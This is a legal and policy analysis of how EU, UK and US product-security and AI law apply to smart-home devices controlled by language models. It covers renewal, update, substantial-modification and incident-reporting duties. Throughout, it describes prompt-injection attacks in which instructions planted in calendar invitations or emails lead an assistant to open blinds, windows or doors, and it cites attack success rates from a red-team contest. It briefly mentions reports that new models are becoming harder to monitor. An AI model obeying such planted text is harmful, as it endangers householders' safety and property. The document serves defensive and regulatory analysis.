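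The FCC would keep its security label current mainly by having manufacturers renew it. A committee of interested parties recommended renewal every five years and argued that a shorter period would be a burden. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that the agency's public safety bureau prefers three years, because a longer gap could leave consumers with "outdated cybersecurity protections". To renew, a manufacturer would have to meet the programme's current requirements, including any adopted since the last certificate.

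Three years between label renewals is reasonable for a lock's firmware but very long for a language model. At its pace in the spring of 2026, Google would publish about 150 sets of release notes for its home assistant in that time. Renewing the label after every update would be unnecessary, since most don't affect security, but a change of model is rarer and could reasonably trigger a new test.

The QR code offers a partial remedy, because the registry is online and can change after the box leaves the factory. An entry could show when the manufacturer last replaced the model and whether anyone had tested the new one. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks after sale for baby monitors, home security cameras and products for children. Such checks could be unusually efficient for a cloud-based assistant, because a laboratory that tests one speaker learns something about every speaker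 that uses the same model, although the result would hold only until the provider changed the model again.

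## Does AI law cover what product security law leaves out?

AI law doesn't fill the gaps in product security law for most household devices. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, has requirements that would address both manipulated commands and accidental errors. But these requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, which few homes will contain. Companies that build language models have separate duties under the Act, mostly about documentation and very large-scale dangers. Britain and the US have no comparable law.

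### When a home assistant counts as high-risk

An AI system usually counts as high-risk because of the product it belongs to. To qualify this way, it must be a "safety component" of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act, or be such a product itself. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, which is carried out by an independent body. The list includes the laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment and gas appliances, but not the Cyber Resilience Act.

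In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified what a safety component is. An AI system that only provides convenience, automation or help for the user isn't one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Companies sell home assistants for convenience, so whether these assistants count as safety components depends on whether their failure would create that danger.

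The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpret failure to include wrong outputs, outages and gradual declines in performance, even when the cause lies outside the product. A misunderstood request or a planted instruction could therefore count, as long as the danger is more than theoretical and goes beyond discomfort or higher bills. The draft also accepts that a remote service can be high-risk, so a cloud model's status doesn't depend on who developed it, whereas under the Cyber Resilience Act it does.

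The guidelines aren't binding, but Addleshaw Goddard says national authorities are likely to follow them. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

### A lamp, a door lock and two heaters

A lamp meets neither condition. If the model switches it off at the wrong moment, the result is usually annoyance. A Wi-Fi lamp is also radio equipment, and EU law lets manufacturers assess the physical safety of radio equipment themselves.

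A door lock is harder to classify. The European Commission expects most AI in smart home appliances to fall outside the definition of a safety component, but names door locks as a possible exception, especially where children or vulnerable people are concerned. A lock that stays shut during a fire could kill someone, and one that opens at the wrong time could let a toddler out onto the road. The risk of burglary alone probably isn't enough, because the Omnibus exception covers dangers to health and safety and doesn't mention property.

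Even a dangerous lock probably doesn't meet the condition on third-party assessment. Its maker can assess its physical safety without a third party, but can do the same for its cybersecurity only by following harmonised standards. The Commission's draft treats this conditional self-assessment as equivalent to a third-party requirement, which might have made some locks high-risk. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* described an earlier Commission document that took a similar approach to AI-based cybersecurity components in connected devices. But under the Omnibus, an assessment no longer counts if a law requires it solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. The radio rules on cybersecurity protect networks, personal data and payments, so the assessments they require probably no longer count.

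The Cyber Resilience Act may also require an independent assessment of smart locks, but this doesn't affect their status under the AI Act because its Annex I doesn't list the Cyber Resilience Act.

An electric heater that comes on in an empty room could start a fire, so the AI that controls it could be a safety component. But the manufacturer can again assess the heater's safety itself, so the AI isn't high-risk.

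A gas heater meets the condition on assessment, because EU law requires an independent body to examine the design of mass-produced gas appliances. Whether its AI is a safety component then depends on what the AI controls. According to the European Commission, a system that adjusts combustion to save fuel is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire, but a system that only schedules the heating isn't one if the worst outcome is a cold room or a large bill. A language model that turns the heating on and off is more like the scheduler, provided the burner's own controls keep it safe whatever the model does.

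A cold room can be dangerous for a frail person, and the draft accepts that a thermostat's failure may cause more than discomfort. An assistant built into a gas boiler could then be high-risk, while the same assistant in a separate wall thermostat would not be, because the maker can assess the thermostat's safety without an outside body.

Motorised windows and garage doors generally count as machinery. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's Annex I where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. The Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules by August 2028. These requirements will matter little for a window motor if its manufacturer can assess it without an outside assessor.

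### High-risk uses

The AI Act also lists uses that are high-risk regardless of the product. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the list covers emotion recognition, so a speaker that infers its owner's mood from their voice could be high-risk. The list does not cover identification in which the person knowingly takes part, such as using a sensor at a door, so a lock that checks a resident's fingerprint would not be high-risk. It also covers safety components used in operating gas, heating and electricity supply networks, but not a heater in someone's bedroom.

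If mood detection made an assistant high-risk, its maker would have to make it robust and secure, and that duty would presumably cover its control of the front door. Removing mood detection would remove the duty without making the door any safer.

### Is third-party assessment a good measure of danger?

The law firm Slaughter and May describes the assessment requirement as a proxy for risky uses. The requirement is practical because manufacturers already know which of their products need an outside assessor, and the makers of televisions and fridges don't have to prove that their AI is harmless. It also gives boiler makers a reason to follow good engineering practice by keeping the burner's safety controls separate from the language model.

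Annex I is a poor measure, though, of what a language model could do in a home. Its product laws reflect older hazards such as gas and pressure, so two heaters that could both start a fire are treated differently because of their fuel. Adding the Cyber Resilience Act to Annex I would bring in some locks, and the safety-component condition would still exclude most harmless software. But assessors under that Act check for security weaknesses, not whether a model misunderstands people, so manufacturers would need further tests. The case for covering locks that a model can open is still strong, since the Commission recognises that a lock's failure may endanger people.

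### What high-risk status would add

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their life. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and how the provider measured this. The system must be able to cope, for example by using a backup or fail-safe, with errors that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. It must also resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour, including through inputs designed to make the model err. A calendar invitation written to make a language model open a window closely matches this kind of input.

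Article 15 therefore covers mistakes that involve no attacker, which the Cyber Resilience Act's security rules probably leave out. The provider of a high-risk assistant would have to measure how often it misunderstands people, as well as how often strangers can manipulate it. The provider would also have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

High-risk status would also help a manufacturer that licenses its model from another company. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act requires the supplier and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. If a boiler maker gives a general assistant a high-risk purpose, the boiler maker becomes the provider. The assistant's original provider must then explain known limitations and failure modes and allow access for testing. The original provider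 can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and many chatbot companies would have good reason to do so.

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets that act's essential requirements is deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers them. The European Union repeated this rule in the Omnibus to make it easier to find. The rule saves the manufacturer from proving the same thing twice, but it doesn't cover Article 15's requirements for accuracy and robustness. It may also help less with a licensed model, because a finished cloud service is outside the product that the declaration describes. The rule doesn't extend Article 15 to ordinary lamps and locks.

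The Commission's planned guidance on how the two laws interact doesn't seem to have appeared yet. The Omnibus separately requires guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the AI Act with the product laws in Annex I, but those guidelines needn't address the Cyber Resilience Act.

### When the high-risk rules apply

The Omnibus postponed both sets of high-risk requirements, mainly because the technical standards were late:

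| Route to high-risk status | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A listed use, such as emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| A safety component of a regulated product, such as a gas heater | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI was available by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. That standard covers quality management. The others were still in development, so a manufacturer couldn't yet look up how resistant to attack a system must be under Article 15.

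AI law is also lenient on older designs. If a company sells the first unit of a boiler with high-risk AI in July 2028, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the AI system's design. The Cyber Resilience Act is stricter because its start date applies to each unit.

### Duties on companies that build language models

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own systems. The chapter has applied since August 2025, although the Commission could fine providers under it only from August 2026. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers must also keep technical documentation and explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build systems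 with it, but providers of open-source models are largely exempt from these two duties.

The duty to inform other companies is the most relevant to household devices. A lock maker that builds a voice service on a commercial model is entitled to this information even if the lock isn't high-risk, but not to the results of every attack test. A speaker maker that adds a finished assistant such as Alexa+ may get less, because Amazon, rather than the speaker maker, builds on the model.

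Further duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The law presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The voluntary Code of Practice that explains these duties focuses on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation of people. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes how a provider should divide responsibility for such risks among its staff, from managing the risks to checking that the controls work.

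A flaw that let someone switch on heaters in a million homes at once might pose a systemic risk, especially if it overloaded the electricity grid, while a model that opens one family's window doesn't. Attack tests done for other purposes could also make a model safer in the home, but a provider can meet these duties without testing the model with home devices such as locks.

The Commission's enforcement seems to follow the same priorities. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Officials and outside advisers were also considering AI agents as a topic for future advice, which could eventually cover assistants that operate devices.

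### The UK and the US

Britain has no general AI statute, and the government's March 2026 proposals for AI-enabled products aren't yet law.

The US has no general federal AI law either. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm from an assistant unlocking one front door would fall far below that threshold.

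### Which arrangements fall outside both kinds of law

For a lamp, a lock or an electric heater in the EU, the AI Act therefore adds little to the Cyber Resilience Act:

| Arrangement | Does the Cyber Resilience Act cover the model? | What the AI Act usually adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own model | Yes, as part of the product | General model duties for the same company |
| Licensed model | No, if it is a finished service | Information for the company that builds the assistant |
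| Cross-brand assistant | Yes, in the assistant company's own speaker or app, if it also built the model | General model duties, or information from an outside supplier |
| User-connected model | Only if it is part of an installed app from the same company | General model duties, with exemptions for open-source models |

The model can fall outside the device-security requirements of both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act in two arrangements. In the first, the device maker buys a licensed model as a finished service, though the maker still has its own duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. In the second, the householder uses a user-connected model through a website or directly from Home Assistant. The AI Act places no duties on the householder because it exempts private use.

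The European Commission's draft could in theory bring some general chatbots back under the high-risk rules. If a company presents its AI as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that, under the draft, linked AI systems are assessed as a whole when their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting an assistant into parts. But a safety component must be part of a regulated product, or intended to be. A chatbot that a householder links to a boiler is unlikely to meet that test, and one linked to a door lock would still fail the condition on third-party assessment.

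## What update duties apply when the model changes?

Language models have much shorter lives than the devices they control. A heater may stay on the wall for ten years or more, while its voice control provider may replace the model every year. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the heater's manufacturer to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years in most cases, and to reassess the product after certain changes. It doesn't require anyone to keep a particular model running. The legal effect of a model change depends heavily on whether the manufacturer or its supplier made it.

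### How long support must last

Under Article 13(8) of the Act, the manufacturer sets the support period, which also covers the product's components. The period must be at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time, in which case it matches the expected use. Products that last longer than five years need longer support, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. Orrick says the manufacturer has to consider factors including what users expect and what the product is for. If market surveillance shows that support periods for a type of product are too short, the Commission can set a minimum for that type.

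The maker of a wall heater would struggle to defend a five-year support period if its heaters usually last ten years. It must tell buyers the month and year when support ends.

In Britain, the manufacturer only has to publish the date support ends, and can choose an early one. The same heater could have guaranteed support until 2029 in Britain and 2033 in France. But a company that has already written a security update for French customers has little reason to withhold it from British ones.

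The Act's update rules fit firmware better than they fit a model in a data centre. Where applicable, security updates should install automatically by default, but users should be able to opt out or postpone them. A household can't postpone a model change on remote servers. The manufacturer must also keep each security update available for at least ten years, which is easy with a firmware file but makes little sense for a cloud model that customers never download.

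### When a change creates a new product

The Act treats a product as new after a substantial modification, meaning a change that affects its compliance with the essential security requirements or its intended purpose. The European Commission suggested in its March 2026 draft that manufacturers ask four questions about a software update:

- Does it create new routes for a threat, such as another interface or a new dependence on an outside service?
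- Does it make new kinds of attack possible?
- Does it make a known attack more or less likely?
- Does it change how much damage a known attack could do?

If every answer is no, the update probably isn't substantial. If any answer is yes, the manufacturer must reassess the risks and check whether the product still meets the requirements.

Even a small change can be a substantial modification. In one of the Commission's examples, an app gains a "remember me" option that stores login credentials on the device. This is a substantial modification because a thief could steal the credentials, and the manufacturer had not considered that risk. A much larger change, such as adding group chats to a messaging app, may not be substantial if the original risk assessment covered it and the manufacturer had planned the safeguards.

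Three kinds of change are common in a voice assistant. The company can replace the model, give it permission to use another tool, or edit the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. The likely results under the four questions are:

| Change | New routes or attacks | Likelihood or damage | Substantial? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New model version with the same permissions | Usually none | Unknown until somebody tests it | Probably not, if it resists manipulation at least as well |
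| Permission to unlock doors, for an assistant that could only switch lamps | Planted text could now open a door | Much greater damage | Probably, unless the original assessment covered it |
| System prompt edited to make replies shorter | None | Probably little change | Probably not |
| System prompt edited to remove a confirmation before opening windows | No new route | Attacks become more likely to succeed | Probably |

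An update that gives the model a new permission is the easiest case to classify. The Commission describes a dashboard that displays data from machines and later gains the ability to adjust and restart them. That update is a substantial modification because it changes the dashboard's purpose from showing information to controlling equipment. The same change occurs when an assistant that could only report whether a door was locked becomes able to unlock it.

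A new model version is harder to judge because nobody can tell from the code how it will respond to a planted instruction, so the manufacturer has to test it. The manufacturer could try to cover future versions in the original risk assessment, as the Commission allows for encryption. In the Commission's example, switching to a stronger encryption method is not a substantial modification when the product already supports several methods and the manufacturer has assessed them all and planned to retire the weaker ones.

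The comparison is limited because the manufacturer in the example had examined the replacement in advance, and nobody can examine a model that doesn't exist yet. But the manufacturer can decide in advance what text any future model may read, which commands it may issue and what ordinary software will check before a door opens. If those limits hold whatever the model outputs, a new version changes the risk much less. A manufacturer that relies on the model to choose safe actions has a weaker case for treating replacing the model as routine.

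### The burden of frequent releases

Google updates its home assistant almost weekly, so a full assessment after every change would be impractical. SCHUTZWERK recommends a short security review before each release, covering what has changed in the product's interfaces, data flows, permissions and dependencies. Doing this review doesn't require the manufacturer to carry out a new conformity assessment. Even after a substantial modification, the manufacturer can reuse tests and documents for the parts that the change doesn't affect.

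Home assistants could still be significantly affected because they are in one of the Act's "important" categories. Unless the manufacturer has fully applied a suitable harmonised standard or an accepted alternative, it needs an outside assessor. A substantial change to the assistant could then require the manufacturer to return to that assessor before release, which would delay replacing a model that is easy to manipulate.

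Manufacturers may respond by writing very broad risk assessments that define the assistant's purpose as controlling any device in the home. This would help only if they had also assessed the risks of each kind of device and planned protections, rather than just mentioning future functions.

### Who changed the model?

Under the Act's scope tests, a cloud model that the manufacturer developed is usually part of the product, so when Google replaces the model behind its own speaker, it changes its product and has to work through the four questions. When Amazon replaces a model behind Alexa+, a Sonos speaker may also respond differently, but Sonos has changed nothing and the licensed model is not part of its product.

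In its March draft, the Commission took the view that when an outside cloud provider makes a major change to its own service, this is not in itself a substantial modification of the product that uses it. According to Sorena's *FAQ item index*, a summary of the draft, the Commission also encouraged manufacturers to make sure such providers keep them informed about changes.

The final guidance probably keeps this position. Addleshaw Goddard reports several amendments on substantial modification, none of which reverses it. The consultancy Star says the final text leaves necessary third-party processing outside the product's conformity assessment. If Amazon's new model made the speaker riskier, Sonos would still have to update its risk assessment, but it wouldn't have to treat the speaker as a new product.

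The position is different if the manufacturer chooses to start using an outside service. In another example from the draft, a company replaces its own system for managing encryption keys with one that a third party runs. This is a substantial modification because the product now depends on a service that the original risk assessment didn't consider. A speaker maker makes a similar change when it replaces its own command software with a licensed language model.

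Technical details of the contract could also affect the result. Developers who pay for access to a model can often choose a fixed version and move to the next one when they are ready, or they may be able to use a general name that the supplier redirects to its latest version. A lock maker that uses a fixed version has to edit its own software to move to a new one, so it is changing its product and must ask the four questions. A competitor that uses the general name doesn't have to edit anything, so the company that chose the more careful option, a fixed version, could end up with more legal work, as it might under the US label's test of control.

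It would be harsh to hold Sonos responsible for every change Amazon makes, since Sonos may not know about a change in advance and its speakers could suddenly need a new assessment. But somebody should test the new model with the speaker, and the exception doesn't ensure that anyone does. A contract requiring notice and a trial period would help, if the device maker is large enough to get one.

### A heater that outlives its model

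Suppose a voice-controlled electric heater goes on sale in March 2028. Its maker licenses a language model to interpret requests and promises five years of security support, until March 2033.

The model is unlikely to last as long as the heater's support period. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it from general developer access in January 2026, after 22 months. Google retired the last stable version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2025, a year after releasing it. OpenAI offered developers a preview of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it that July. If models last between one and two years, the heater will need three to five of them during its support period.

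In January 2029, the supplier announces that it will withdraw the heater's language model in March. Two months is realistic, since Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. The heater maker has to choose a replacement, adapt its cloud software and test whether the new model understands requests and resists planted instructions. If the change is a substantial modification, the maker also has to reassess the affected parts and sign a new declaration before making the modified product available.

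Commentators differ on how a substantial modification affects the support period. Orrick and Addleshaw Goddard report that the manufacturer must reconsider the period, but that it isn't automatically reset or extended. SCHUTZWERK and Star write that each substantially modified software version needs its own support period. These can both be true if the manufacturer has to state an end date for the new version but may keep March 2033. That would make sense for the heater, because a new model in a data centre doesn't make the heating element last longer.

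The maker might instead drop voice control because it is no longer worth the cost. The Act would probably allow this, because the support period is about handling vulnerabilities, and a heater without voice control has fewer of them. The maker would still have to supply security updates for the heater's firmware, app and remaining cloud software until 2033. It should also have planned for the model becoming unavailable for any reason, because a heater that stays on when nothing can interpret "turn it off" is a safety risk.

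If the heater maker had built its own model, it would control the retirement date. Article 13(10) lets a manufacturer stop fixing an older version of its software if users can move to the latest one free of charge and without additional costs. According to Lewis Silkin, which quotes the final guidance, those costs include having to buy new hardware. A cloud model easily passes this test because the customer doesn't have to do anything. But if the model runs on a chip inside a home hub and its successor needs a faster chip, the maker may have to keep fixing the old model.

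### When the whole service closes

Losing the cloud service can disable a device completely. Revolv sold a hub for about $300 that controlled lights, locks and other household devices. Nest, a sister company of Google, bought Revolv in 2014. It shut down the hub's cloud service in May 2016, and the hubs stopped working.

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission investigated whether disabling the hubs was unfair to customers. In their closing letter that July, they wrote that reasonable consumers wouldn't have expected the hubs to become inoperable, and that disabling them would cause substantial harm that people couldn't reasonably avoid. They recommended no action, partly because Nest had sold few hubs and was offering refunds.

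The Cyber Resilience Act's support period probably wouldn't have kept the Revolv hub working, since Nest closed the service for business reasons and nobody had exploited a weakness. EU consumer sales law is more useful, because a 2019 directive requires sellers to make sure buyers receive the updates that keep a connected product in line with the contract. If the contract includes a continuous digital service, the seller is responsible for faults in that service for at least two years. Someone who bought the heater in March 2028 and lost its advertised voice control a year later would therefore probably have a claim against the shop. The claim would be weaker if the loss came in 2031, even though the heater's security support would still have two years to run.

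### An old speaker with a new assistant

A smart speaker that went on sale in the EU in 2024 might understand only fixed commands until its manufacturer sends an update connecting it to the manufacturer's own language model. The date of that update could decide whether the Act's main requirements ever apply to the speaker.

Under Article 69(2), only a substantial modification on or after 11 December 2027 would bring the speaker under these requirements. If the speaker gets its language model in 2026, it remains exempt from everything but reporting. The current EU security rules for wireless devices don't cover it either, because they started to apply in August 2025, after this speaker went on sale.

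The same update would probably be a substantial modification if it arrived in 2028. The new assistant may follow instructions planted in calendar invitations and emails, a risk that fixed commands didn't create. The update also makes existing threats more serious if the assistant can now operate locks and windows. Under the Commission's draft, the manufacturer must be able to show a market surveillance authority, on request, that updates to an old product are not substantial.

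It is less clear how much of the speaker would then have to comply:

- The Commission's March draft would have required the manufacturer to comply with the Act "in its entirety".
- Orrick reports that, under the final guidance, a substantial modification doesn't oblige anyone to bring the entire old product into compliance.
- Star writes that the duties cover only the affected parts, unless the change undermines the security of the whole product.
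- Addleshaw Goddard describes a similar limit, but for modifications by someone other than the original manufacturer.

Star's version is close to Article 22(2). Sorena explains that this article limits the modifier's duties to the affected part unless the change affects the cybersecurity of the whole product. It covers people other than the manufacturer, importer or distributor, so it doesn't directly apply when a company upgrades its own speaker. When someone else modifies a product that already complies with the Act, the original manufacturer remains responsible for the rest of it. Nobody has that responsibility for a speaker from 2024, so limiting the duties to the new assistant would leave the old wireless software and microphone controls outside the main requirements.

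The difference may be small for a language model that takes over the speaker's main function. The model receives every request and can send commands to other devices, so it is easy to argue that the update affects the security of the whole speaker. A manufacturer could reply that planted text may mislead the model but doesn't weaken the encryption of the speaker's Wi-Fi connection. On that view, the manufacturer would have to secure the assistant, its permissions and the software that checks its commands, but not the radio.

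The result could differ when a manufacturer licenses the model from another company. Suppose that in 2028 Amazon moved a 2024 Sonos speaker from the old Alexa to Alexa+ by changing only its own servers. Under the exception for outside providers, this wouldn't in itself be a substantial modification of the speaker. If Amazon moved an Echo of the same age to its own Nova model, it would be changing its own product. Perhaps only the Echo would then come under the Act, even though both owners would get much the same assistant.

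Under these rules, companies benefit from upgrading old devices before December 2027, when the main requirements apply. Google plans to retire the old Google Assistant four months earlier, in August 2027. The timing may be unrelated to the Act, but speakers that move to Gemini by then will avoid the question of whether the move was a substantial modification. Later changes to Gemini could still bring those speakers under the Act.

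Some manufacturers will object that the rule discourages them from improving old products. A company might avoid the paperwork by leaving an outdated assistant on a 2024 speaker in 2028, and that assistant could have security problems too. Limiting the duties to the affected part answers much of this objection. There is also good reason to check old hardware before giving it a more powerful assistant, since its designers may never have considered that it would be used to open doors.

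A householder who connects a chatbot to an old speaker or lock doesn't become a manufacturer, but a business that installs new assistants on used speakers and resells them could.

### Updates that reduce a weakness without removing it

Retraining a language model usually makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out, and it can also change how the model responds to other inputs. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, did well on prompt-injection tests but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

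The Commission generally doesn't treat security updates as substantial modifications, because their purpose is to reduce risk. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance makes an exception for updates that introduce new or increased risks the manufacturer didn't foresee in the original assessment. Retraining a model can reduce one risk while increasing another. The manufacturer therefore can't rely on the label "security update" and has to compare the old and new models, including their resistance to attacks the retraining wasn't meant to address.

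The Act also requires manufacturers to supply security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible. Manufacturers can do this for a filter that detects planted instructions, or for a new confirmation step before a window opens. They may not be able to do it when they retrain the model, because the same release can make the model more resistant to planted instructions and change what "turn off the kitchen" does.

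The hardest requirement to apply is that products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. If the vulnerability is the model's general tendency to follow planted text, retraining hasn't removed it from any current model. If it is a particular attack, such as opening a window through a calendar invitation, the manufacturer can often remove it by changing what the assistant reads or which commands it can issue. This narrower reading better fits the Act, which defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical conditions. The model may still follow planted text, but an adversary gains little from that if the model can't open the window.

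Retraining alone often won't be enough even on the narrower reading. Suppose retraining cut the success rate of attacks on a home assistant from 8.5% to 0.5%, the highest and lowest rates among models in the Gray Swan contest. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the success rate. An attacker would need about eight attempts for an even chance at 8.5% and about 139 at 0.5%, but an attacker can easily send 139 emails. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and the assistant's filters may block repeated messages, so these numbers only illustrate the problem.

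The manufacturer can weigh the possible damage, so a remaining chance that planted text will switch off a lamp is probably compatible with an appropriate level of security. The same chance is much harder to defend for a front door, where a PIN would stop most of the attacks that get past the model. A manufacturer probably hasn't met the requirement if it knows of a repeatable attack that opens the door and its only fix is a model that fails less often.

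The requirement applies when the product reaches the market, while the duty to handle vulnerabilities continues throughout the support period. A speaker that leaves the factory in 2030 must therefore be free of exploitable vulnerabilities that its manufacturer has learned about since 2028. If the speaker uses the manufacturer's own cloud model, fixing that model for the new speaker will usually fix it for older ones too. If the fix is a button that the user must press before a door unlocks, older speakers may not have one, and the manufacturer would have to either provide another confirmation method or turn off unlocking on them.

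## Who must report an attack on a model-controlled device?

In the EU, Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act requires the manufacturer of the product that contains the exploited weakness to report the attack. This duty has applied since 11 September 2026, 15 months ahead of the Act's main requirements. When different companies make the motorised blinds, the speaker and the language model, it can be hard to tell which product contains the weakness, and sometimes nobody has to report the attack.

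### What manufacturers have to report

Article 14 covers actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Many failures of home assistants don't meet this definition because they involve no malicious actor, such as when an assistant mishears its owner and opens the blinds. The Act's preamble also exempts good-faith research, so the calendar experiment on Gemini would not have required a report.

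It is less clear whether pranks count, because the Act doesn't define "malicious". Someone who opens forty strangers' blinds for fun is probably acting maliciously, but a shop that hides "recommend our products" on its website and accidentally disrupts a home assistant may not be.

An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could introduce malicious code. According to the preamble, such incidents affect how the manufacturer develops, produces or maintains the product, as when an attacker inserts code into its security updates. A severe incident doesn't have to involve an attacker, since the manufacturer must state in its first warning whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. If a company accidentally released a version of its assistant that no longer asked for confirmation before unlocking doors, it might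 have to report this within 24 hours even if nobody had exploited the error.

### Forty homes, hour by hour

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in calendar invitations, and an assistant that reads them opens the blinds in forty homes. The company that sells the assistant also built its language model.

| Time | Event | The company's duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 11 January 2027, 09:00 | Two customers complain that their blinds opened by themselves | Assess the complaints without delay |
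| Tuesday 12 January, 15:00 | Logs from forty homes show the same invitation just before the command | The company is now "aware", and the deadlines start |
| Wednesday 13 January, 15:00 | | Latest time for an early warning, which lists the EU countries where the company knows the product is on sale |
| Friday 15 January, 15:00 | | Latest time for details of the attack, the company's response and what users can do |
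| Wednesday 20 January | The assistant starts asking for confirmation before it opens blinds | The final report is due within 14 days |
| Wednesday 3 February | | Last day for the final report on the severity, the impact, the fix and any information about the attacker |

For a severe incident, the final report is due one month after the detailed notification.

According to SCHUTZWERK, the Commission's guidance treats a manufacturer as aware once an initial assessment establishes "with a reasonable degree of certainty" that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product. Two complaints aren't enough, nor is a published attack method that nobody is known to have used. But the company can't delay reporting until it understands everything. Lewis Silkin quotes the guidance as requiring manufacturers to update their notifications "progressively" as they learn more.

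A company that doesn't log what its assistant read before issuing a command may never reach the reasonable certainty this test requires, so poor record-keeping could delay or prevent a report. The maker of the blinds has even less evidence, because it sees only valid commands.

The company must also inform the affected users and, where appropriate, all users.

The company must send its final report within 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available. It can therefore send the report once it has added the confirmation step, even though the model is still susceptible to the attack.

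### Old products and old attacks

The reporting duty covers products that were already on the market, and it continues after their support period ends. A manufacturer may therefore have to report an attack on a speaker from 2024 that the Act doesn't require it to fix. If the manufacturer never provides a fix or a mitigation, it has no deadline for the final report.

Manufacturers don't have to report exploitation they knew about before 11 September 2026. However, Addleshaw Goddard notes that the duty applies if a manufacturer knew of the vulnerability before that date but learns only later that someone is exploiting it. Google has known since February 2025 that calendar invitations could manipulate Gemini. If a criminal found a way to do it again today, Google would have to report the attack.

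### Where the reports go

Manufacturers report through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) confirmed in mid-September that the website was live. Each report goes to ENISA and to the national incident response team in the EU country where the manufacturer mainly takes its cybersecurity decisions. If no EU country meets that test, the report goes to the team in the EU country where the manufacturer has the most staff. For Google, the country may well be Ireland.

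The national team passes the report to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is on sale. It can delay this in exceptional circumstances, for example if a fix is due shortly. It also gives the market surveillance authorities the information they need, so a report could lead to questions about whether the product complies. Under the Act, reporting doesn't in itself increase a company's liability, so that companies aren't discouraged from doing it.

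Anyone may voluntarily report a vulnerability under the Act, but the platform doesn't accept voluntary reports yet. ENISA has postponed them to a later phase and hasn't set a date, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. For now, a maker of blinds that noticed something odd would have to contact a national team another way.

Little information is available about the first three months of mandatory reporting. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre announced on 11 September that it had begun, but neither ENISA nor any national authority seems to have published the number of reports. ENISA's first report on trends isn't due until September 2028, and it goes to a group of national authorities. Small companies have less reason to meet the 24-hour deadline, because the Act exempts them from fines for missing it.

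### Which company has to report?

The answer for the forty homes depends on who built the model and how it reached the blinds:

| Arrangement | Who must report? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own model | The company that sells the speaker or app | Its cloud model is part of the product |
| Licensed model | Perhaps only the supplier, if it sells a product containing the same model | A finished service is outside the speaker |
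| Cross-brand assistant | The assistant's company, at least if it built the model | The weakness is in its speaker or app, and the blinds obeyed a valid command |
| User-connected model | The chatbot company, if the householder installed its app; otherwise probably nobody | A model used through a website or directly from Home Assistant is a service |

Licensed models are the most difficult case. If all forty homes had Sonos speakers with Alexa+, Sonos could say that the weakness is in Amazon's service, not its speaker. Amazon sells the Echo, which uses the same service, but might reply that nobody attacked an Echo. That reply is weak if Amazon's own Nova model issued the commands, because the Act's test is whether someone exploited the vulnerability "in a system", which need not be an Echo. The reply is stronger if the requests went to Claude, which is closer to a third-party component.

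The speaker maker should, however, report the attack if its own software contributed to it. For example, if the maker wrote the code that lets the model open blinds without confirmation, the missing confirmation step is a weakness in its product.

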